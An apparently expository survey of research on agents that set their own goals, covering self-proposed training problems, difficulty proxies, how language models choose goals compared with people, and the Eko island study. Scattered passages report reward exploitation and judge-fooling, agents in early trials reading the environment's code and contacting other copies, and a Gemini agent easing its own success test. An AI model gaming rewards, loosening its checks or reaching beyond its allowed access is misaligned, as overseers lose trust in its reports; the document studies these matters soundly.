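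The model then attempts the problem several times. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing it is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward for proposing a problem is 0 if the model never or always solves it, and 0.75 if the model solves it a quarter of the time. The solver's reward is 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted answer. Proposals that fail Python's checks also get −1.

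Zhao and colleagues say that this rule favours moderate difficulty, but a single success earns the most. With eight attempts, one success is worth 0.875 and four are worth 0.5. Luck softens the effect, because a very hard problem will usually get no successes at all and earn nothing. For a problem with a true solve rate of $p$ and $n$ attempts, the average reward is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

where the second term is the chance that every attempt fails. With eight attempts this is highest when $p$ is about 0.26, and with 64 attempts when $p$ is about 0.06. So the number of attempts, which looks like a technical detail, partly decides how hard the model's exercises become.

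### What Absolute Zero's models gained

Zhao and colleagues trained several models and tested them on standard benchmarks in programming and mathematics. The scores below average the two subjects.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

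Among the Qwen models, larger ones gained more. The 7-billion-parameter model practised only on programs, but its mathematics score rose more, from 23.9 to 39.1, than its programming score, which rose from 56.6 to 61.6. Models that other teams had trained on human-written programming problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

The model's combined score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. This lead is small, given that two of the six mathematics benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so a single question changes the score on one of them by 3.3 points. The model led because it was fairly good at both subjects, while several models trained on human-written mathematics did better in mathematics alone. For Llama, human-written problems worked better overall, raising the average to 20.5.

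"Zero data" refers only to this last stage of training. The models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code, and the researchers had chosen the three types of exercise, the reward and the checks. Within those limits, the results show that a model can improve by practising on problems it wrote itself, and some of the improvement carries over to other subjects.

Zhao and colleagues also reported that the Llama version occasionally wrote concerning chains of thought, which they call an "uh-oh moment", and they recommend work on safety-aware training. The training did nothing to discourage such text because the rewards covered the answer and its format but not the content of the reasoning. The same rewards would not have discouraged it on human-written problems either. Testing whether self-set problems make concerning reasoning more common would require training the same model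 on both kinds of problem and comparing the results.

### Problems bred from other problems

*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) also had a model produce its own exercises, but by rewriting existing ones. The system starts from templates for school-level word problems and keeps an archive of problems sorted by setting, such as scientific or recreational. In one problem, fog takes 256 minutes to cover every 9 miles of a city 72 miles across, so it covers the whole city in 2,048 minutes.

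The model can change this problem by moving the fog to a scientific experiment, adding an irrelevant sentence about rooftops, or altering the mathematics. The first two changes keep the old answer, while the third requires the model to find a new one. In one rewritten version, the fog slows steadily to half its starting speed, so the solver has to find an average speed. A rewritten problem enters the archive only if it scores higher than the current problem for that setting.

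The score, called learnability, is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's solve rate. It is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and about 0.19 when $p$ is 0.25. Unlike Absolute Zero's reward, it peaks at middling difficulty, reaching 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5.

Röpke and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested it on new word problems, harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and MATH-500, a set of competition-style questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

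| Training | Word problems | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 77.4 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| Templates at random | 85.4 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 62.6 |
| Templates chosen by learnability | 87.6 | 64.2 | 46.4 | 63.2 |
| New settings | 94.1 | 84.1 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| All three changes | 94.1 | 83.7 | 65.5 | 69.6 |

The third row separates the effect of choosing problems from the effect of inventing them. Choosing templates by learnability left the model worse than before training, and about as bad as choosing them at random. The model improved only when it could also write new versions. But some of the rewriting adds clauses, much as the harder tests do, so the model may have practised problems similar to those in the tests. The gain on MATH-500 is smaller than the margin of error.

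Many of the rewritten problems were also wrong. Röpke and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, check them for errors, before and after training.

| Kind of rewriting | Invalid before training | Invalid after training |
|---|---|---|
| New settings | 22% | 36% |
| All three changes | 44% | 37% |

Before training, problems with higher learnability were less likely to be invalid, so the score helped filter out mistakes, but after training they were more likely to be invalid. Röpke and colleagues suspect that a stronger solver makes it harder to write problems that are both new and correct, so faulty ones take up more of the archive. The system rewards the model only for solving problems, and Röpke and colleagues suggest also training it to write problems, as Absolute Zero does.

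### Why middling difficulty is only a proxy

Difficulty and learning progress can come apart in several ways, as these invented examples show.

| Problem | Solve rate now | Solve rate later | Learnability now | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and unfamiliar | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Sound but familiar | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Wrong answer in the key | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
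| Needs a method taught by easier problems | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

The third row may explain part of what happened with DéjàQ. A strong model solves most sound problems nearly every time, so those problems score close to zero. If a problem's answer key is wrong, the model still matches it some of the time, perhaps by making the same mistake, so the problem looks moderately difficult for as long as it stays in the archive.

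Even with a correct answer key, a proposer can be rewarded for tasks that teach the solver almost nothing. For example, Absolute Zero's proposer could write a program that scrambles its input through thousands of arithmetic steps and returns only whether the result is odd or even. The program runs and always gives the same output for the same input, so it passes every check. The solver can guess right about half the time, which earns the proposer a reward of about 0.5.

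Designers still have good reasons to use difficulty. Measuring it takes only one batch of attempts, while measuring progress takes two and is more easily distorted by luck. Some training methods also depend directly on difficulty. GRPO, the method used in DéjàQ, compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all the attempts succeed or all fail. The quantity $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a result that is either 1 or 0, so it measures how much the attempts can be expected to differ. However, the model may still learn nothing useful from a problem with high variance.

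Moderately difficult goals have also helped agents outside mathematics. In the simulated science kitchen described earlier, Teodorescu and colleagues found that agents did significantly better by the end of training if they followed sequences of goals they were already moderately good at.

Measuring learning progress would reveal the wrong answer key, because the solve rate on that problem never changes. It would miss the fourth problem at first, because the solve rate there hasn't changed yet. Identifying such a problem early requires a prediction like those Pappalardo and colleagues got from a language model.

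### Goals that have no reliable success test

The systems with the most reliable tests accept the narrowest goals. Absolute Zero leaves out programs with any randomness because a correct answer could differ from the output of a given run. It also leaves out anything Python can't check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a kitchen is tidy. In Little-Zoo and Crafter, the game detects success only for goals its designers built in. The mathematics gains show that practice on checkable problems can help with other checkable problems. None of these experiments measured whether it helps with goals that a program can't check.

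A language model, like the ones that score results for LMA3 and SIMA 2, can judge a much wider range of goals but makes more mistakes.

Random mistakes by a judge need not ruin a choice based on learning progress. If a judge errs 9% of the time in each direction, like LMA3's, a true success rate of $p$ appears as

$$0.91p + 0.09(1-p) = 0.09 + 0.82p$$

Every change in the true rate then looks 18% smaller than it is. Since this affects all goals equally, each goal's share of practice stays the same.

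Mistakes in judging success are more serious when the agent can learn to cause them. OMNI-EPIC's robot could pass a test of climbing onto a wall by driving into the wall's side. As a robot learned this trick, its measured success rate would rise quickly, and a selector based on learning progress would have it practice the goal more while the trick was becoming reliable. Zhao and colleagues checked success with Python instead of a learned judge partly to avoid such exploitation. For goals that Python can't check, designers can compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones, as Colas and colleagues did. They would have to repeat the comparison during training, because an agent can later find a new way to fool the judge.

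## How language models' choice of goals compares with people's

OMNI and many later systems are built on the assumption that a language model can predict what people find interesting. Few researchers have tested that assumption by giving people and models the same free choice of goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) did so by having five language models play the potion game described earlier, which 175 students had played for a 2024 study.

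### The alchemy game

When Molinaro and colleagues designed the game for people, they built hidden links between some of the six recipes that players have to find.

| Potion | Ingredients | Possible sequences | Hidden link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two basic ingredients | 12 | – |
| B | Two basic ingredients | 12 | – |
| C | Four basic ingredients | 24 | A's recipe and B's recipe combined |
| D | Four basic ingredients | 24 | None with A or B |
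| E | Two ready-made potions | 12 | Potions A and B |
| F | Two ready-made potions | 12 | None with A or B |

If A is frog followed by mushroom, and B is butterfly followed by horseshoe, C might be frog, mushroom, butterfly, horseshoe. A player who knows A and B and suspects a link can find C and E with very little searching.

Players first made 12 practice attempts at potions the game assigned. They then made 144 attempts at potions they chose, followed by a surprise test. The test gave them four attempts, without feedback, at each of the six potions and at two new ones, whose recipes were the first and second halves of potion D's recipe. The test was necessary because a player could succeed on nearly every free-choice attempt by repeating one recipe, yet know almost nothing about the game. Players earned no extra payment or course credit for learning recipes.

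The models played in text. Every prompt contained the rules, the list of potions and a record of all earlier attempts, and the model named a potion and then one ingredient at a time. Four were general-purpose models from 2025. The fifth, Centaur, was trained by other researchers on psychology experiments to predict how people behave in them. Each model played 50 games.

### What the models chose

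Molinaro and colleagues measured how widely players spread their free choices with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of choices that went to potion $i$. Choosing all six equally often gives $\ln 6$, or about 1.79, and always choosing the same one gives 0. A player who chose one potion 140 times and another 4 times would score 0.13. The table shows averages.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
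|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success while choosing freely | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Success on the same potions at test | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Share of two-ingredient potions | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Share of repeated choices | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Entropy | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

People typically learned one recipe after another and then rehearsed them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 usually found one easy recipe and stayed with it. The models succeeded far more often than people while choosing freely, but each had a median test score of 0.17, which is what a player would get for knowing one recipe out of six.

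Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. The term may be too harsh, because the prompt explained the rules but gave the models no aim. Making the same potion 140 times is a bad way to learn the game, but nobody had told GPT-5 to learn it. Most of the students did learn the game, though, without being promised anything for doing so.

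Claude Sonnet 4.5 also repeated itself, usually without success. In at least half of its games it never made the potion it had chosen. The six potions have only 96 possible sequences in total, so in 144 attempts it must have retried sequences that the record in its prompt showed to be wrong. Its favourite potion was the first on the list in all 50 games. This also explains why its share of two-ingredient potions looks similar to people's. In some games it chose almost nothing else, and in others it hardly chose them at all, presumably depending on which potion came first.

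Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, choosing easy potions and repeating its choices about as often as people did. It learned nearly every recipe in nearly every game. It still spread its choices a little less than people did, and its test scores barely varied, while people's ranged widely. People got only 15% of their attempts at the two new potions right and Gemini only 9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

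### How much depends on the setup

Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort, which might have made it look less thoughtful than it can be. When they repeated the experiment and told three models to reason for up to 100 words before each choice, GPT-5 became even more repetitive, choosing the same potion again 98% of the time. The paper describes the improvement as limited, but Qwen3 changed more than that suggests. Its repeated choices fell from 94% to 69%, and its test score doubled to 0.38. The prompts allowed only a weak form of reasoning, because the models couldn't see their earlier thoughts on later turns. Pan and Xie (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, had found that most models explored worse than people in Little Alchemy 2, a game about combining elements to discover new ones. The only exception was o1, an early model trained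 to reason at length.

Telling the models that they were undergraduates taking part for course credit made little difference to GPT-5 or Qwen3. Gemini behaved even less like people, going through all six potions in order about ten times per game, compared with twice for the human students.

Changing the game's wording from potions to acrobatic moves, while keeping the same structure, raised Claude's success while choosing freely from 0.07 to 0.45. Claude still repeated 96% of its choices, so the new wording helped it find recipes but not vary its goals.

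The students had played on a screen and the models in text. To check whether this explained the difference, Molinaro and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play a copy of the students' online game. It received the same instructions as the students and used medium reasoning effort. It repeated 84% of its choices, whether or not they had worked, and its entropy was 0.30. Some of its failures may have come from trouble with the screen, but this run makes it less likely that GPT-5 repeated itself only because of the text prompt or too little reasoning.

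A second game tested how long players stick with a goal. Players fill a fishing net with one kind of animal and lose the contents if they switch to another. People often keep filling a net when switching would be better. GPT-5 stuck with its goals longer than people did, and Claude switched in only 10 of its 40 games, once in each. Gemini and Qwen3 stuck with their goals about as long as people, though the human data were public and may have been in Gemini's training data. A model that matches people in this game makes the same mistake they do. Molinaro and colleagues say that matching people is not always desirable, and that the danger is in ignoring how far models differ from them.

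The alchemy game has only six goals, all written by the researchers, and newer models have replaced all the ones in the table. It doesn't seem to have been repeated with models from the second half of 2026. The closest comparison is *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), in which people and agents running on Claude Opus 5 had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In games that stayed the same from one episode to the next, consecutive sequences of actions had an average similarity of 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for people. After a poor episode, people set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Players were given the goal in these games, so the results show how agents search rather than what they choose to pursue. They suggest that newer agents still stay with a familiar approach longer than people do.

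### Goals invented from a room full of objects

In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) compared goals that people and a model made up themselves, whereas players of the alchemy game chose from a menu. They gave 176 people a list of 25 or 32 living-room objects and asked them to imagine passing the time in that room. Each list included either another person or a mannequin. Each participant invented at least three tasks, each with a goal and a scoring system.

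GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did the same in two versions. One received only the instructions, and the other also received one participant's personal values and thinking style.

| Share of tasks | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a personal profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| Several players, when another person was in the room | 58% | 29% | 24% |

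When GPT-4o was given a profile, 74% of its tasks were mental or artistic. Human participants who valued openness to change invented tasks that other people rated as more novel and more fun. Giving GPT-4o the same values in its prompt did not reproduce that pattern.

Yet a separate group of 75 people, who didn't know where the tasks came from, rated GPT-4o's tasks as more novel and more fun than the human ones. They only read descriptions of the tasks, so good writing may have raised the ratings considerably. The comparison was also uneven because it included all 575 human tasks but only the first task GPT-4o produced for each profile.

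Lu and colleagues suspect that training on human approval makes this worse, since it rewards answers that sound engaging and discourages routine ones like cleaning. A household robot that took its practice goals from GPT-4o might practice music much more than tidying.

### Which mathematics problems are interesting

An interestingness model has to judge tasks rather than choose or invent them. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of judgment directly. In the study, 63 people who had studied some college mathematics rated 18 problems, mostly from American school competitions, from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. They spent at least a minute on each problem. Twelve language models rated the same problems 20 times each.

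The models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings, depending on the model. When the researchers split the people into two halves, one half's ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted the average person's interest about as well as other people did. However, there were only 18 problems, and any judge should find one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", uninteresting.

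The models did worse at reproducing the disagreement among people. Mishra and colleagues measured the average shift, on the 100-point scale, needed to give a model's ratings the same spread as people's. By this measure, two halves of the human group differed from each other by 9.5 points. Mistral 7B, a small model, differed from people by 12.4 points, and GPT-5 and o3 each differed by more than 21. The pooled ratings of four models, three of them from the Mistral family, were as close to people's as the two human halves were to each other.

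Models' interest ratings also tracked their difficulty ratings much more closely than people's did. Difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in interest ratings for the average person and 90% or more for the reasoning models. An agent that uses such a model to find interesting tasks may only be getting a second estimate of difficulty.

In a separate survey, 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated the importance of various reasons for finding a problem interesting, such as a simple and elegant statement. Their answers covered the whole scale. Most models gave only one or two different answers to each question, even when the researchers asked it 50 times.

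The most worrying result for agents that set their own goals is that models were poor at predicting which model-written problems people would prefer. Three models wrote 90 competition problems, and the researchers removed the faulty ones. People found the rest fairly interesting, with average ratings of about 60. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the human ratings, which accounts for only about 11% of the variation and could have been due to chance. The model-written problems tended to differ in content from the human-written ones, so a model that judges one kind well may not judge the other well.

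*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that when models both wrote lists of options, such as baby names, and ranked those options, the two stages interacted in unexpected ways. This interaction may affect which options the models say they prefer.

### Many copies, one taste

In the alchemy game, copies of the same model tended to choose in the same way, by settling on one potion. GPT-5, Claude and Qwen3 never went through all six potions in a row in any of their 150 games. Copies still differed in other ways, as Qwen3's success rate varied more from game to game than people's did from person to person.

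This uniformity helps designers in one way, because testing a few copies reveals a lot about the rest. But a bad habit also affects every copy at once, and running more copies may not uncover more stepping stones. On Picbreeder, a picture that one visitor ignored could still appeal to another with different tastes, whereas a thousand copies with the same taste could all discard it.

Researchers disagree about how uniform language models are in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves and resemble each other when answering open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objected that the earlier study never measured how much people's answers resemble each other, and found more variety when it repeated part of the work. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) included human answers and found that models' answers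 clustered more tightly than people's in every language tested. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. Mixing models should therefore add some variety, as it did with the mathematics ratings. None of these three studies looked at goals, however.

### What this means for interestingness models

The alchemy results do not apply directly to OMNI, because GPT-5 had to make the potion it chose, while OMNI's language model only sorts tasks for another agent to practise. OMNI also weights tasks by learning progress, so its agent would soon have spent almost no time practising the potion that GPT-5 kept making.

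Agents like Voyager have less protection, because the language model picks the next task itself and nothing measures progress. Voyager's prompt does ask for diverse discoveries, though, which the alchemy prompt didn't. Molinaro and colleagues didn't tell the models to learn as many recipes as possible, or ask them which potion a given player should practise next. If GPT-5 did well under either instruction, that would mean it can judge which goals are good but doesn't do so by default, and designers could fix this by adding a sentence to the prompt.

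Having to do the work can affect what a model chooses. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they selected, and they chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. An agent with this preference might avoid dull but useful practice, such as collecting ever larger amounts of wood, which OMNI's language model does not have to do itself.

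The mathematics study is a more serious challenge to interestingness models because it tested whether language models can judge what people find interesting. Its favorable result, for problems written by people, applies best to Crafter and BabyAI, where people also wrote the tasks. OMNI-EPIC's judge mostly rates tasks written by another language model, and the study found only weak agreement with people on model-written problems. Results from competition mathematics may not carry over to robot obstacle courses, so designers would need to have people rate a sample of the tasks that their own judge accepts and rejects.

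A language model can help an agent learn even if it finds different goals interesting than people do. OMNI's agents learned more tasks in Crafter, and that result holds whether or not GPT-3 shares people's interests. Gemini also learned more recipes than the students. The comparisons with people mainly weaken the claim that a language model can represent human interest, which matters most when the goals it picks affect people.

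## What agents do when left without a task

In the alchemy game, models could choose only among six potions. Voyager could explore a whole world, but its prompt told it to discover as many diverse things as possible. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT removed both the fixed set of choices and the assigned goal in *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026). They gave a coding assistant a body on a simulated island and recorded what it did for thirty hours.

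### Life on the island

The agent, Eko, is Claude Code running on the model Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers added a program that keeps it going, a folder of files that serves as its memory, and six commands for controlling its body: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The island has flat-topped platforms of different heights and a tall column called the Spire. It also has twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, which Eko can pick up. Eko reads a list of every object's position, size and colour, and never sees an image.

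Cloos and colleagues ran thirteen copies of Eko, each alone on its own island. Each session opened with the word "Begin". Whenever the agent ended its turn, the program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour the program cleared the agent's context and reset the island, so towers disappeared and lost objects returned. The agent's folder carried over between resets, with its log of past events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs the agent had written for itself.

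The hourly reset also kept the agents busy. In trials with longer sessions, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops of doing nothing.

Another problem in early trials was that the agents could access the rest of the computer. Some read the code that defined the island, or came across other copies' runs and started interacting with them. Some worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. For the main runs, the researchers restricted each agent to its own folder and its own island.

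Agent 9 spent part of its first hour trying and failing to climb the Spire. It recorded as fact in its notes that the rock could not be placed anywhere. In the second hour it tried again, placing the rock higher up. This worked, and it put two cubes on top of the rock to make a ladder to the Spire. An hour later it found that throwing the rock hard produces extra cubes, and it used 31 cubes to spell its name. It then threw the ring into the ocean by accident and built a stone heart as a memorial. After the ring came back with the next reset, the agent used it as a basketball hoop. From hour 15 it laid out a new pattern on the ground every hour, including a sundial and several constellations.

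Other agents started the same way but did different things. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Four built a tower of at least ten blocks. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform. It drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, and these figures included a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. Some agents rested, replying to the automatic message with a single full stop and not moving their bodies.

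### Four signatures of play

Cloos and colleagues compared these records with what historians, philosophers and biologists have written about play, and found four features that those writers describe.

- The agents made up rules they didn't need. Agent 1 put eight cubes around a monument and tried to hop round the whole circle without touching the ground.
- They came back to an activity and changed it. Agent 1 began by throwing a block and catching it. Over the next day it added a walk between throw and catch, then a second object, and finally juggled a block, the rock and the ring.
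- They pretended. Agent 10 laid out twelve blocks as a clock face and, at 16:00, stood at four o'clock as the hour hand.
- They held their goals lightly. Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026) describes an agent whose tower collapsed. It didn't rebuild the tower, but arranged three of the fallen blocks and named the arrangement "Hubris".

A language model searched the transcripts of the thirteen runs for such episodes and found 495. Its instructions were to count only episodes with physical activity on the island, and it could report none.

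The fourth feature is the hardest to establish. In one episode, agent 1 set out to put the ring on top of the Spire, then switched to a lower platform, and then to a third place, because the ring wouldn't fit in the first two. The language model classified this as a goal held lightly, but an agent with an assigned task would also look for an easier target after failing twice. The "Hubris" episode is better evidence, since the agent could presumably have built its tower again.

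In another episode, an agent corrected its own success test. Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two blocks, and the program reported fifty cycles in 2.4 seconds without a missed catch. A block takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down once, so the agent concluded that the program had been grabbing each block again just after letting go. It cancelled the record and added a pause between cycles. The first pause was too short and the attempt failed, but a longer one produced ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. By then the agent had built a monument to an earlier record that was mostly false.

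An agent that judges its own success can easily do well by keeping its test loose. Eko made its test stricter and lost a record as a result. Cloos and colleagues chose this episode because it was striking, so it isn't evidence of how often Eko catches such mistakes.

### How the agents did on assigned tasks

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each agent four tasks, allowing one hour and a fresh island per task. They gave the same tasks to thirteen new agents that were identical to the originals except for their blank memory files.

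| Task | After thirty hours | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | About the same, and all above 4 blocks |

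The experienced agents did clearly better on three of the four tasks. The groups were small, so luck could have played a part. If experience made no difference to the first task, a gap as large as 8 against 2 would still turn up about 4% of the time. Gains on three tasks are harder to explain by luck.

The comparison shows that thirty hours of doing as they liked helped the agents more than no practice, but not whether it helped more than practice somebody else had chosen. Testing that would take a group that spends its thirty hours on tasks set by a person, or one that copies the activities of one Eko agent in the same order. Neither the main text nor the appendices include such a group. Voyager's experiments left the same question open. A group told to spend thirty hours writing a manual of the island would be an even harder test, since a manual is roughly what the experienced agents brought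 with them.

In one transcript, a newcomer was asked for five-block towers. It built two and announced that the goal was met, because twelve cubes are enough for only two. It then looked for things it hadn't tried, and set itself the "fun challenge" of climbing a platform to fetch the rock. After putting the rock down, it noticed a new cube. It threw the rock to see whether more would appear, and ended up with at least five towers.

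So a newcomer can learn the most useful trick on the island in under an hour, and thirty hours may be far more than an agent needs. But this agent found the trick only after it had stopped working on its task. The assigned goal seemed finished, and something the agent did for another reason made a better result possible, a pattern Lehman and Stanley would recognise.

### Editing the notes

The model's weights never changed, so anything the experienced agents learned had to be in their files. To check this, Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's log and knowledge file. They ran both the edited and original versions five times on each task.

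Without its knowledge of how to make cubes with the rock, Agent 2 went from an average of six towers to two, the most that the original cubes allow. Its scores on the other three tasks stayed the same. Without its knowledge that a block flies higher when thrown during a jump, Agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire than before, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

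Agent 7's notes contained the mistaken claim that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that throwing them worked better. After the researchers deleted this claim, the agent built significantly taller towers.

This comes close to the test that Amayuelas and colleagues proposed for where an agent's learning is stored. Eko's skills survived the hourly clearing of its context, and particular skills disappeared when the researchers removed particular notes. The evidence is strong for the three agents that the researchers picked, but five runs with one agent's notes don't show whether the result holds for other agents. Three edits tested on four tasks also give twelve comparisons, so one could look significant by chance. Agent 1's improvement after losing a skill is the result I would most want repeated.

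The edits don't show where useful notes have to come from. If a person had typed the instructions for the rock into agent 2's file, deleting them would presumably have had the same effect.

A wrong note can keep an agent from learning a skill. Agent 12 recorded in its knowledge file, as verified, that jumping barely lifts the body, and advised later sessions not to waste time on climbing. It never got onto a platform in thirty hours or in the tests afterwards, though other agents climbed by jumping and moving at the same time. Every agent had instructions in its memory file to correct beliefs that turned out to be wrong, but an agent is unlikely to discover that a belief is wrong if the belief stops it from trying. Agent 9 overcame a similar belief because it happened to try the rock again. MAGELLAN picks a fifth of its goals at random, so it would have sent agent 12 back to the platforms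 regardless of its notes.

### The throw that surprised the designers

The researchers had planned for agents to discover the rock's effect but didn't know that their island also allowed the mid-jump throw.

In hour 6, Agent 1 threw a block upward while rising in a jump. The block peaked at 32.24 units, about six more than the agent had predicted. The agent had already measured a peak of 19.55 for a block thrown straight up from standing. It suspected that the block was picking up some of the body's speed. If so, a block thrown on the way down should peak lower than one thrown from standing, even though it starts from higher up. The agent tried this, and the block peaked at 16.27.

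The island's code confirms the idea. The velocity of a thrown object is

$$\vec{v}_{\text{object}} = s\,\hat{d} + 6\,\hat{y} + 0.35\,\vec{v}_{\text{body}}$$

where $s$ is the speed of the throw (10 at most), $\hat{d}$ its direction and $\hat{y}$ points straight up. Take an upward throw at speed 10. From standing, the block leaves at 10 + 6 = 16. If the body is rising at 10, it leaves at 19.5, and if the body is falling at 10, it leaves at 12.5. Height grows with the square of speed, so the block in the rising throw climbs about half as far again as in the standing one.

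The paper counts the agents that made this discovery in two ways. Seven agents mention jumping before a throw as a technique in their memory files. Six agents meet a strict standard. They explained that the object takes on some of the body's velocity, and they ran a test that ruled out other explanations, such as a higher starting point. So at least one agent wrote down the technique without working out why it works, or without properly testing its explanation.

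The researchers didn't know about the rule because Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had added the velocity term on its own when it wrote the island's code from a general description. In the real world, too, a ball thrown from a moving car keeps the car's speed, and a language model will have read about this many times. Eko had to notice that this applied on the island and check. The same kind of background knowledge also misled one agent, which decided that the ring flew further than other objects because its shape was aerodynamic, even though the island has no air.

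### How much came from the instructions

The researchers gave Eko no task, but they did describe its personality to it. A file named SOUL.md, which the agent read at the start of every session, described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The system prompt called it "a being living in your world".

To see how much this mattered, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and cut the system prompt to little more than the location of the folder and the way to reach the island. After thirty hours, these agents' notes showed no clear difference in range of activities from those of agents with the file. However, the researchers looked only for activities on a fixed list, in both the notes and the transcripts. They didn't search these five runs for episodes of play, so it's unknown whether agents without the file would pretend as much. It's also unknown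 whether they would learn as much, because the 13 experienced agents in the later tests all had the file.

The five agents also kept some of the guidance, because their otherwise blank memory file still had instructions to mark each claim as verified or as a hypothesis and to note what would confirm or refute it. Infobae quotes Norelli as saying that Eko has a rather scientific attitude. Those instructions would encourage that attitude in any capable model, so a fairer test would start from an empty file.

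The researchers also gave the full instructions, with the description of a curious Eko, to agents running on other companies' models.

| Agent | Runs | Described as curious | Range of activities | Play episodes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | Yes | Wide | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reduced prompt | 5 | No | No clear difference | Not counted |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | Yes | Much narrower | 15 |
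| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | Yes | Much narrower | 22 |

Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files. Telling an agent that it is curious is evidently not enough to make it behave like Eko. The model seems to matter more, though each model also ran in its own company's coding software, which could account for some of the difference.

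Within the Claude family, a judge gave Opus a play score for the first ten hours about five times that of Haiku 4.5, the smallest model tested. The score is a total across all of an agent's episodes, so it partly measures how much the agent did.

### Agents with nothing but text

An agent's environment limits what it can do. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave his agents no simulated world to act in. They could save notes and send messages to a human operator, who answered but didn't usually start conversations. The prompt told them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Szeider ran six models three times each, with ten cycles per run, and the note an agent wrote at the end of one cycle opened the next.

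He sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Seven agents gave themselves projects, including all those running on GPT-5 and o3. One o3 agent designed a new version of an algorithm modeled on ants' scent trails and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it traced through the code step by step and found four bugs. Another four agents experimented on themselves. The remaining seven, including all three on Claude Opus 4.1, wrote about the nature of their own existence.

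Szeider concludes that some models have very stable tendencies. The low temperature he used, between 0 and 0.2, makes this less certain. At that setting a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so three runs of the same model should look alike anyway. He also derived the three patterns from the same runs he then sorted into them.

One of the agents that experimented on itself, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its notes instead. For its next attempt it made the test easier, predicting only that it would do something in the category of "internal reflection", which covers reading its notes. Eko's juggler, by contrast, had responded to a suspicious result by making its test harder to pass.

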